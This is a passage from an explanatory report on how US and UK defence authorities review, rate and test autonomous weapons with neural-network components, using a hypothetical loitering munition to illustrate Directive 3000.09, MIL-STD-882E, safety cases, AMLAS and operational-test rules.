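The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign before formal development and again before fielding. The third signatory is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. A working group supports these officials and includes members from the offices responsible for law, operational testing and AI, among others.

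For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's buying process. For others it starts after the preliminary design review. At that stage the munition's developers might have a prototype network, but probably not the weights they will eventually field. Reviewers therefore base the first approval mostly on designs and plans and the second mostly on results.

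| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training let them exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attack within the intended limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for risks to them | No separate item |
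| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing to a standard that suits the harm a mistake could do | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and developers have shown they can reprogram it quickly to correct bad behaviour |
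| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Only the first review lists the risk to bystanders as a separate item, and the final network may not exist at that point. Officials can still consider this risk in the second review, because the tests have to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. For a weapon with a learned component, the second review is the more informative time to assess the risk, because until then no one can measure how often the finished network mistakes a bus for a tank.

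The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. The Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing these engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not mean reducing risk as far as possible, because a weapon could do that by never attacking anything. This is sensible, but it leaves reviewers to decide what level is acceptable. A network that mistakes 1% of other vehicles for the tank might produce several false matches in a busy town and none in an empty desert. Given the same test results, reviewers could reasonably approve mode B for the desert and refuse it for the town.

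Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum levels of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, and the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all their non-AI elements. For the AI elements, the Under Secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer share the duty of writing testable requirements for putting the department's AI principles into practice. Those principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A requirement derived from "reliable" might be a good one, but someone still has to turn that word into a numerical threshold for buses.

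A later version of the weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Teaching the munition's network to recognise a second model of tank would change its targets, so it would probably require a new review. It is less clear whether retraining the network on a few thousand more pictures of the first tank would require one. All the weights might change slightly while the weapon's purpose stayed the same, and the directive gives no measure of when a change in weights amounts to a substantial change in the algorithm. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by stating in the original approval which kinds of retraining it covers.

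### The waiver for urgent need

Any of the signing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Department of Defense does not define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver.

The waiver lifts only the requirements for senior approval, including the lists in the table above. The services must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it, because those duties are in other parts of the directive. With a waiver, the army could field mode B without the three signatures. It would still have to test the network, but no official outside the army would necessarily have to judge whether the results were good enough.

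Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised the waiver and the secrecy of the process. The argument for a waiver is that delay can also put lives at risk, as the grounding of Britain's Chinook Mk 3 helicopters did in Afghanistan. But this supports only a temporary waiver, with a review after the emergency.

Congress has dealt with part of the secrecy by requiring the Pentagon to report to its defence committees. Basumallik and colleagues trace three such requirements through the annual National Defense Authorization Acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each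 waiver. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

These reports go to the committees, and the public may never see them. Section 1061 also doesn't require the Pentagon to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close. A waiver with no end date could last for years after a single notice and might not appear in later yearly reports.

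### The update that was due in September 2026

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version created the working group and added the AI principles, which the department had adopted in 2020. The basic approach of reviewing certain autonomous weapons without banning them dates from 2012.

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required yearly reviews of the directive after that. The directive had by then become part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

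NSPM-11 does not specify which parts of the directive to change, and its general policy could support making the directive either looser or stricter. The White House complains of "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI. It also orders them to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11's definition of robustness is demanding because it includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. For the munition, that could mean recognising tanks in snow even if the developers had planned only for summer.

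Other signs suggest a move towards faster approval. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". An update in that spirit might widen the exemptions or require fewer signatures. It could equally keep the review and set deadlines for it, which would save time without removing anyone's responsibility.

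No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, so withholding a new one would be a change of practice. If a new version exists, the 2024 defence act entitles the committees to a briefing on it. Until one is published, outsiders can check a weapon only against the 2023 text.

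### What Congress may add

Congress is also considering putting parts of the policy into law, which would make them harder for a future secretary to change. The two versions of the 2027 defence bill take different approaches.

The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the update would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. For mode B, this would at least prevent a later argument about whether the officer who marked the map or the soldier who launched the munition was responsible.

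The Senate committee's draft, finished on 10 June 2026, is much more detailed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and add testing criteria. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop them, and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. The military would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee nonetheless urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

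The repository could be especially useful for learned components. One report of a munition briefly locking onto a bus before its operator aborts the attack is weak evidence of a pattern, but twenty such reports from different units might reveal that the network fails on buses of a certain colour. A lack of this kind of data hampered the inquiries into the Patriot failures.

Another Senate requirement, that weapons keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, would be harder to meet. The munition can transmit the data, which are the picture and the network's scores. If "logic" means the reason the network gave a high score, the developers may have nothing to record except the weights. Congress could mean something simpler, such as the rule that the munition attacks when the score passes 0.95, but it would need to clarify this in the final text.

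The draft would also give the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation the job of ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing a network in snow, at dusk and on targets under camouflage netting takes many flights, and a smaller office would oversee fewer of them.

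Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so lawyers could disagree about whether it would survive. They suggest that Congress might preserve some power to deviate from the rules, and that a detailed law could expire after a year or two so that Congress has to revisit it.

None of this is law yet. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Their main objection was to the war in Iran, not to the provisions on autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the bills as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. No agreed final text appears to be public. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links only to House versions, though it may be out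 of date.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

A new military command may soon buy many of the weapons that the directive covers. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to a one-page memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

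The command's legal powers are still undecided. The memo gives officials until 31 December 2026 to discuss with Congress the command's proposed powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a military service. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. Vincent reports that the command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly with industry, but does not report who would approve those weapons.

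The 2023 directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would cover the new Autonomous Warfare Command. But the Department of Defense requires only the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to submit weapons for senior review. Other combatant commands have duties about using weapons but not developing them. If the new command gets the power to develop and buy its own munitions, the updated directive should name it among the bodies that must submit them. Otherwise officials could spend months arguing about who must submit mode B for review.

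### How other militaries approach approval

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for over a decade without agreeing on a definition, according to Just Security. Their national policies also start from different assumptions.

The UK's main document is JSP 936, on dependable AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI from office tools to weapons. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for overseeing the ethical risks. The munition's network would be covered in both modes, with the amount of scrutiny depending on the assessed risk. This avoids the American problem of a weapon being overlooked because someone classed it as semi-autonomous, but it relies on people assessing the risk honestly. A 2022 ministry policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select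 and attack targets, which is about as open to interpretation as the American wording.

NATO leaves the approval of weapons to its members. In October 2022 it created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared standard could help a country that wants to buy the munition from an ally, because the buyer's officials would know what evidence the ally had already collected. They would still have to decide whether that evidence was enough for their own terrain and enemies.

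In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described a series of controls over a weapon's whole life, including legal review, testing, training and the rules for particular operations. Under this approach, no single approval has to be enough on its own, so a commander could still forbid mode B near a town after officials had approved the munition for service.

French and Chinese statements focus on which weapons are acceptable at all. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond the limits humans had set, but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Mode B would probably be acceptable to the committee, because the operator sets the area and the type of target. China told the UN talks in 2022 that the features of unacceptable autonomous weapons include being impossible to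 stop once started and learning during use in ways that exceed human expectations. A munition with frozen weights and an abort button has neither feature, but it could still hit the bus. Judging how likely that is requires evidence about the particular network. The American directive is more useful for this than a list of forbidden weapons, even though it leaves some terms undefined.

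## Rating the risk and arguing that the component is safe

The officials who approve a weapon depend on safety engineers to tell them how much harm it could do and how thoroughly it has been checked. American engineers work this out largely from tables. In Britain, the developer writes an argument that the weapon is safe enough and chooses the evidence to support it.

### Severity and probability

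The American tables are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E. It deals with mishaps, events that unintentionally cause death, injury or damage. It would be a mishap if the loitering munition hit a bus by mistake, but not if it destroyed an enemy tank.

Engineers list the hazards that could lead to a mishap and give each one a severity class.

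| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

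They then choose a probability: frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable or eliminated. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Severity and probability together give a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A hazard that could kill someone is High if it is likely to happen at some time in the life of the item, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if it is improbable. Developers can get such a hazard below Medium only by removing it, and training or warnings do not count.

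The scale has no severity class above a single death, so a mistaken attack on a truck with one driver gets the same severity rating as one on a full bus. In September 2023 the Pentagon issued Change 1, which amended the standard to cover civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits, which include a definition of civilian harm and a reminder to identify requirements for reducing it, but no new severity class. The policy behind the change also called for features such as a way to abort an attack after launch, which would help in both of the munition's modes.

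### Why software gets a separate rating

A manufacturer can estimate how often a fuze will fail by firing a few thousand and counting the duds, but the Department of Defense does not accept this approach for software. According to its standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Software fails when it meets conditions that expose a fault, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise. The Patriot's clock error mattered only after many hours of running, so a good record from short runs did not predict the failure at Dhahran.

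A neural network is a partial exception. Testers can show the munition's network 10,000 pictures of buses, count how many it labels as tanks, and get an error rate that resembles a dud rate. But because of distribution shift, the error rate measured in summer could be far lower than the rate in snow.

JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the software-safety authorities of the US armed services, recommends that engineers set the probability of software failure to 1 in fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that can lead to a mishap. Engineers thus assume the software will fail and see what else would prevent the mishap. Suppose that in mode A the operator notices and aborts 19 out of 20 dives on the wrong vehicle. The fault tree then gives a 1 in 20 chance of hitting it. In mode B, with nobody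 watching, the chance is 1. These numbers show how heavily each design relies on the network, but they are not forecasts.

To rate the software itself, engineers replace probability with control, which is how much the software can do before a person or an independent device can stop it. They combine control with severity to get a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
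|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
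| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not have to act to prevent a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor gives safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the amount and kind of checking that the software needs:

- Index 1: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing.
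- Index 2: the same, without the code analysis.
- Index 3: analysis of the requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing.
- Index 4: safety testing only.
- Index 5: no safety checks.

A programme that skips some of the index 1 tasks has to record the software's contribution to risk as High, but this does not automatically stop the weapon. The programme's manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting a High risk. A representative of the weapon's users has to agree before anyone accepts that risk.

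### The munition's rating

Mode B is category 1 if the munition dives with nobody watching, and category 2 if an operator watches the video and has enough time to abort. Mode A is probably also category 2, because if the network switches to a bus, the operator has only the rest of the dive to abort. Both categories lead to index 1 because the mistake could kill someone.

So 882E requires the same level of rigour in both modes, although only mode B needs senior review under Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, while 882E classifies software by whether anything can stop a mishap in time. Mode B with a working abort button is therefore autonomous under the directive but semi-autonomous under 882E, and lawyers and engineers could easily misunderstand each other when they use these terms.

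882E also covers the unarmed reconnaissance drone that the directive leaves out. If the artillery battery has several independent ways to check the positions the drone sends, the drone's network is probably category 3, which gives it index 2.

### Which analyses are possible for a network

A developer can't avoid these tasks by arguing that the weights are only data, because 882E defines software to include computer data as well as instructions. A briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, points out that the standard gives no detail about what each task involves. The JS-SSA guide is more specific. Its questions for code analysis include whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly, whether the logic is as simple as possible, and whether the code has unintended functions. Reviewers can answer these questions for the program that runs the network,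 but not for the weights.

| Analysis | What reviewers can examine | What they cannot find in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The error rates the network must meet, and whether these follow from the hazards | A definition of the tank that covers every possible image |
| Architecture | Which other parts check the network's output, and what happens if the camera fails | Much about its behaviour, since a network that recognises birds could have the same layers |
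| Design | The choice of network, training method and score threshold | A division of the task into understandable parts, such as one that finds turrets |
| Code | The programs that train and run the network | A weight that they can match to a requirement |

The most serious gap is in the code analysis, because a confusion between buses and tanks would be in the weights.

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly conclude that full index 1 checking of a learned function would probably be impossible. Their main remedy is to give the function less control. If a mistake could kill someone, the best available rating for software that controls dangerous hardware is category 3, which leads to index 2 and removes the need for code analysis. The munition might qualify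 if it could not dive until an operator had confirmed the target and other independent safeguards had allowed the attack.

This solves only part of the problem. Index 2 still requires a design analysis, which reviewers can only partly complete for a network. Index 3 does not require one, but when a mistake could kill someone, only category 4 software, which just informs an operator, can receive that rating. Under the current tables, then, the munition cannot get a rating that would let its developers complete every required analysis.

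An extra person also makes the munition safer only if that person can catch the network's mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. An operator who confirms every target the network proposes would improve the munition's rating but do little to protect the people on the bus.

### What American guidance offers instead

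According to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), Pentagon rules direct engineers to use 882E and a joint handbook on software safety. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) came out shortly before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images. In 2023 a speaker at an NDIA conference noted that 882E contained no guidance on machine learning.

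The Pentagon has since produced some guidance on machine learning and level of rigour. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outline an introductory course for safety engineers that draws on it. One lesson covers a separate criticality index for machine-learning functions, and another covers how to recognise evidence that developers have completed the AI tasks. The outline doesn't include the index or list the tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

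The Navy paper is more open about what replacement tasks might look like. It describes an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, whom a neural network has to recognise in a crowd. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, so the problem is close to the munition's. The paper reports that the usual method of identifying dangerous functions and assigning an index worked without changes, and that the difficulty was deciding what checks the index should then lead to.

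Nagy and Sivapragasam would first require developers to explain why they need machine learning and why no person or conventional device can check its output. Developers would then answer questions about the data, including where the training examples came from, whether there are enough of them, whether an outside body will review them, and whether they prepare the model for corrupted inputs. These requirements apply to any function that developers built from approximations, such as simulated images, or from a sample of the cases it will encounter. The munition's network is one such function, because nobody can photograph every tank in every setting.

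The paper also asks why anyone would use machine learning when every input and output is known in advance. One reason is that the complete table can be too big for the computer, as it is for the flight computer that runs the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For the munition, the questions about data are useful, but they don't set a passing threshold, so a developer could reply that 50,000 pictures are enough and the safety engineer would have no rule for disagreeing.

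A revised standard could supply those rules. A Pentagon working group first considered replacing 882E with an industry standard, but Hales reports that in December 2022 it rejected the only serious candidate, partly because that standard had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording was not contractually binding. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical team had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The plan, subject to approval by the responsible officials, was to publish an 882F and then continue with an 882G. No 882F appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a supplement dated 1 May.

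Specialists disagree about how much needs to change. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that learned components need a specialised safety process. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, which summarises an Army briefing, describes the milder position that the Army's risk assessment can handle new technology but its techniques and criteria need adapting. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, also think that existing processes still work if engineers add methods for machine learning. The Navy's experiment supports them on the early steps, because the hazard analysis did not depend on how the software worked, but less so on the later steps, where the Navy engineers had to write new tasks.

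### The British safety case

In the 1990s, Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 required mathematical methods for the most critical software. Since 2004, the main safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, has instead set goals and let developers choose how to meet them. The developer must produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a particular use in a particular environment. The amount of evidence should match the system's risk and complexity, and developers should also look for evidence against their own claims. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* adds a policy for AI that connects to existing risk management.

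Suppose the munition's network labelled 99% of 20,000 test images correctly. This result supports a claim about safety in northern Norway only if the images resemble conditions there and the rest of the system can handle the mistakes in the remaining 1%. The developer has to argue both points explicitly, and a reviewer can reject the argument.

A safety case can succeed without anyone reading the code, so the developer of an opaque component may offer other evidence. That evidence can still be inadequate, as the comparison with the Dutch helicopters was for the Chinook Mk 3.

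### AMLAS applied to the munition

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages comes with a template for part of the argument.

For mode B, the main claim might be that the munition will attack a civilian vehicle in no more than 1 search in 1,000. The claim would apply only in open country, in daylight, without snow and with an operator watching the video.

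In the first stage, engineers work out how much of the system's safety depends on the learned component. Suppose the operator aborts nine out of ten dives on the wrong vehicle. The network may then start a wrong dive in 1 search in 100. If each search area contains 20 civilian vehicles, the network may mistake about 1 vehicle in 2,000 for the tank:

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/10) ÷ 20 = 1/2,000.

A network that makes this mistake with 1% of vehicles, which might sound good in a sales brochure, would exceed the limit about twentyfold.

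The second stage turns that allowance into requirements for the model. A performance requirement might set the 1 in 2,000 limit, and a robustness requirement might be that the network stays within that limit at every distance and sun angle the claim covers. Developers also have to justify how they measure errors. The camera captures each vehicle in hundreds of frames, so if one wrong frame could start a dive, the error rate for single frames would be the wrong measure.

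The third stage covers data. Developers set requirements for its relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the munition, they would need correctly labelled pictures of the kinds of buses used in the area and of tanks under camouflage netting. They divide the data into one set for training, one for their own tests, and one kept back for verification.

In the fourth stage, the developers choose a type of network, train it and test it, recording the reasons for their choices. In the fifth stage, verification, people who did not develop the model check whether it meets the requirements, using the data that the developers have not seen. They may also use mathematical proof where practical.

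In the last stage, engineers put the model into the complete system and check that it still meets its safety requirements. The model may perform differently if the munition's camera vibrates in flight or its onboard computer processes fewer frames than the one in the laboratory. The engineers also plan for wrong outputs and for conditions outside the claim, for example by making the munition abandon its search if it detects snow.

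If verification shows that the network confuses buses with tanks at dusk, developers can return to an earlier stage and either collect more pictures taken at dusk or exclude dusk from the safety claim. Excluding dusk takes little work and keeps the claim accurate, but it prevents these errors only if troops respect the limit.

None of the six stages requires anyone to understand why the network gives a label. They are useful because they require the developer to write down assumptions that a reviewer can challenge, such as the assumption that operators will abort nine in ten wrong dives. If tired operators abort only half, the munition will attack five times as many civilian vehicles as the claim allows, even if the network performs exactly as required. AMLAS leaves the developer and the approver to decide whether 1 search in 1,000 is acceptable.

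### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry called the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also said that many other safety cases were too long and concentrated on compliance, and that the people writing them set out to show that a system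 was safe instead of finding out whether it was.

For a learned component, a high test score could encourage the same complacency as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. A team that has seen its network get 99% on a test may write the rest of the safety case to fit that score. Opacity makes such a mistake harder to catch, because a reviewer cannot inspect the weights of the munition's network the way an inspector could have looked inside the Nimrod and found the hot pipe near the fuel.

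Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform them. He proposed shorter documents, written with more help from the people who operate the equipment, and suggested renaming them "risk cases". Checklists can also become a formality, since a team could complete every index 1 task in 882E and learn very little.

Some safety engineers also try to counter the bias directly by listing reasons why each claim might be false and investigating each reason. For the munition, one reason might be that the training pictures mostly show tanks in muddy fields, so the network has learned to recognise mud. The team could test this by showing it pictures of buses in muddy fields. This is a good habit, but it can only catch problems that someone thinks to list.

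Independent review is the other common answer, but it doesn't always work. In the Nimrod case, the ministry had hired the company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. Reviewers need the time and expertise to challenge a developer, and confidence that they can say no without losing the next contract.

### A component nobody can read, under each approach

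Suppose the munition's developers have excellent test results but cannot explain how the network reaches its answers. Under 882E, the missing code analysis counts as a High risk, which a senior official has to accept before troops can use the weapon. The advantage is that someone takes responsibility for the uncertainty. But good test results do not make up for the missing analysis, so a carefully tested network could get the same High rating as a poorly tested one.

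Programmes can avoid that rating by changing the list of tasks, which the JS-SSA guide allows if the buyer and the developer both approve. For example, they might replace code analysis with a review of the training data. Once they completed the review, they would have no missing task to record, though the network would be as opaque as before. This is a sensible correction to rules that were never meant for neural networks if the new task is a good substitute, but a weak substitute removes the High risk from the record without removing the danger.

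Under Defence Standard 00-56, the developer can get credit for good tests, for limits on where the munition may fly, and for kinds of evidence that did not exist when the ministry wrote the standard. This suits learned components better. But opacity does not trigger a particular rating, so an approver may never find out how little anyone understands about the network unless a reviewer asks.

The two approaches can be used together. The JS-SSA guide already lets an American buyer ask for a safety case. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from a US Navy research centre, proposes combining AMLAS with level of rigour to help commanders decide whether to use a learned model. A commander would ask whether the present environment matches the training data, whether any other argument covers the differences, and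 whether weak checking undermines the safety case. If snow fell the night before an attack, the commander could look up the munition's main claim, see that it excludes snow, and keep mode B switched off.

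## Testing a learned component, before fielding and after retraining

The figures in a safety case, such as the share of buses that the munition's network mistakes for tanks, have to come from tests. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the weapon, to find and fix faults and check that it meets technical requirements. In an operational test, representative users try the weapon in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. In the United States, each military service runs its own operational tests, and a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the tests for programmes on its oversight list.

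The main rules for operational tests of learned components are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, but no replacement for Manual 5000.101 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train the munition's network, and leaves out generative AI for now.

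### The data, and who may see it

The manual requires a plan covering four sets of data.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the weights, never judging operational performance | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Choosing settings for the training process | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
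| Independent test | Judging the model in realistic conditions, including unfamiliar ones | Testers only |

("Validation" here means tuning the model, not checking that a system meets its users' needs.)

Testers withhold the independent set from developers, who could otherwise tune a network to it, even unintentionally. The Department of Defense says this set must have no "common instance" with the other three. This rule is weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different instances but show the same bus from almost the same angle. To make the set independent, testers should withhold whole flights, and preferably whole locations.

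A data card is a short document that accompanies a dataset and describes where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is for. A model card is a similar document for a model, and gives its intended use and its measured performance in various conditions. The munition's model card might state that the training pictures included no snow, but it can include results only for conditions that somebody thought to measure.

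Test plans must also include several measures of performance, because a single measure can mislead. If the network finds the one enemy tank among 400 other vehicles but also labels four of the others as tanks, it classifies 397 of 401 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 99%. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it finds, is 100%. But its precision, the share of the vehicles it labels as tanks that really are tanks, is 20%.

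### The model alone and the model in the weapon

Under the manual, testers must examine the model inside the weapon and may also examine it by itself. Testing it by itself is quick, since a computer can label thousands of stored pictures in minutes. But the model can perform worse in the weapon than it did in the laboratory. Developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and the manual directs testers to look for the effects. After compression, a bus that had scored just below the threshold for an attack could score just above it.

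Live-fire tests, which normally measure whether a weapon survives attack and destroys its target, must include attacks on the AI. The manual lists data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers use), evasion (deceiving the finished system) and interrogation (querying the system to learn from its responses). An enemy who recovered an unexploded munition could try thousands of paint patterns on its network and put the most effective one on every tank. An average error rate is a poor measure of this danger, because the enemy chooses the images the network sees.

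Testers also have to evaluate whether operators can predict and interpret what the system does and notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The safety case for mode B assumed that operators abort nine out of ten dives on the wrong vehicle. Testers could check this by staging 100 wrong dives without warning the operators. If the operators aborted 90 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. At 82%, the munition would hit nearly twice as many civilian vehicles as the safety case allows.

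The manual calls for "scientific rigor" and statistical significance, but it sets no pass mark and no minimum number of trials. Each programme has to set both according to the risk.

### Advice for developmental testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers non-binding guidance. It starts from the view that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include that the components are opaque and sensitive to small changes in the input, and that developers change these systems so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from any particular test.

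The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, even before the formal programme begins, because developers refine a model many times and each refinement needs evaluation. Testers should also challenge requirements that are impractical to test. For example, testing "no more than one bus in a million" would take about 3 million trials.

Early results can also influence how troops will use the weapon. If the munition's network keeps failing at dusk, the army can plan for daylight attacks while it is still developing its doctrine and training. The guidebook recommends mathematical proof as a supplement to physical tests. It describes AI that only follows rules written by people as "just software" that poses no new problem.

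A companion guidebook covers software that developers release in frequent small updates. The Pentagon issued it on 27 January 2025, a month before the AI guidebook, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants to know that the network mistakes fewer than 1 bus in 1,000 for a tank. Testers show it n buses, each an independent trial, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this perfect score would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can claim 95% confidence once a network with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have had no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

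(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which gives 2,995 trials.

If the network makes one mistake, the testers need more trials to support the same claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the limit in mode B's safety case) | 5,990 | about 9,490 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

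A good network can fail such a test through bad luck. If the limit is one mistake in 1,000 trials, a network that averages one in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials. Running 4,740 trials and allowing one mistake reduces the chance of rejecting this network to about 8%.

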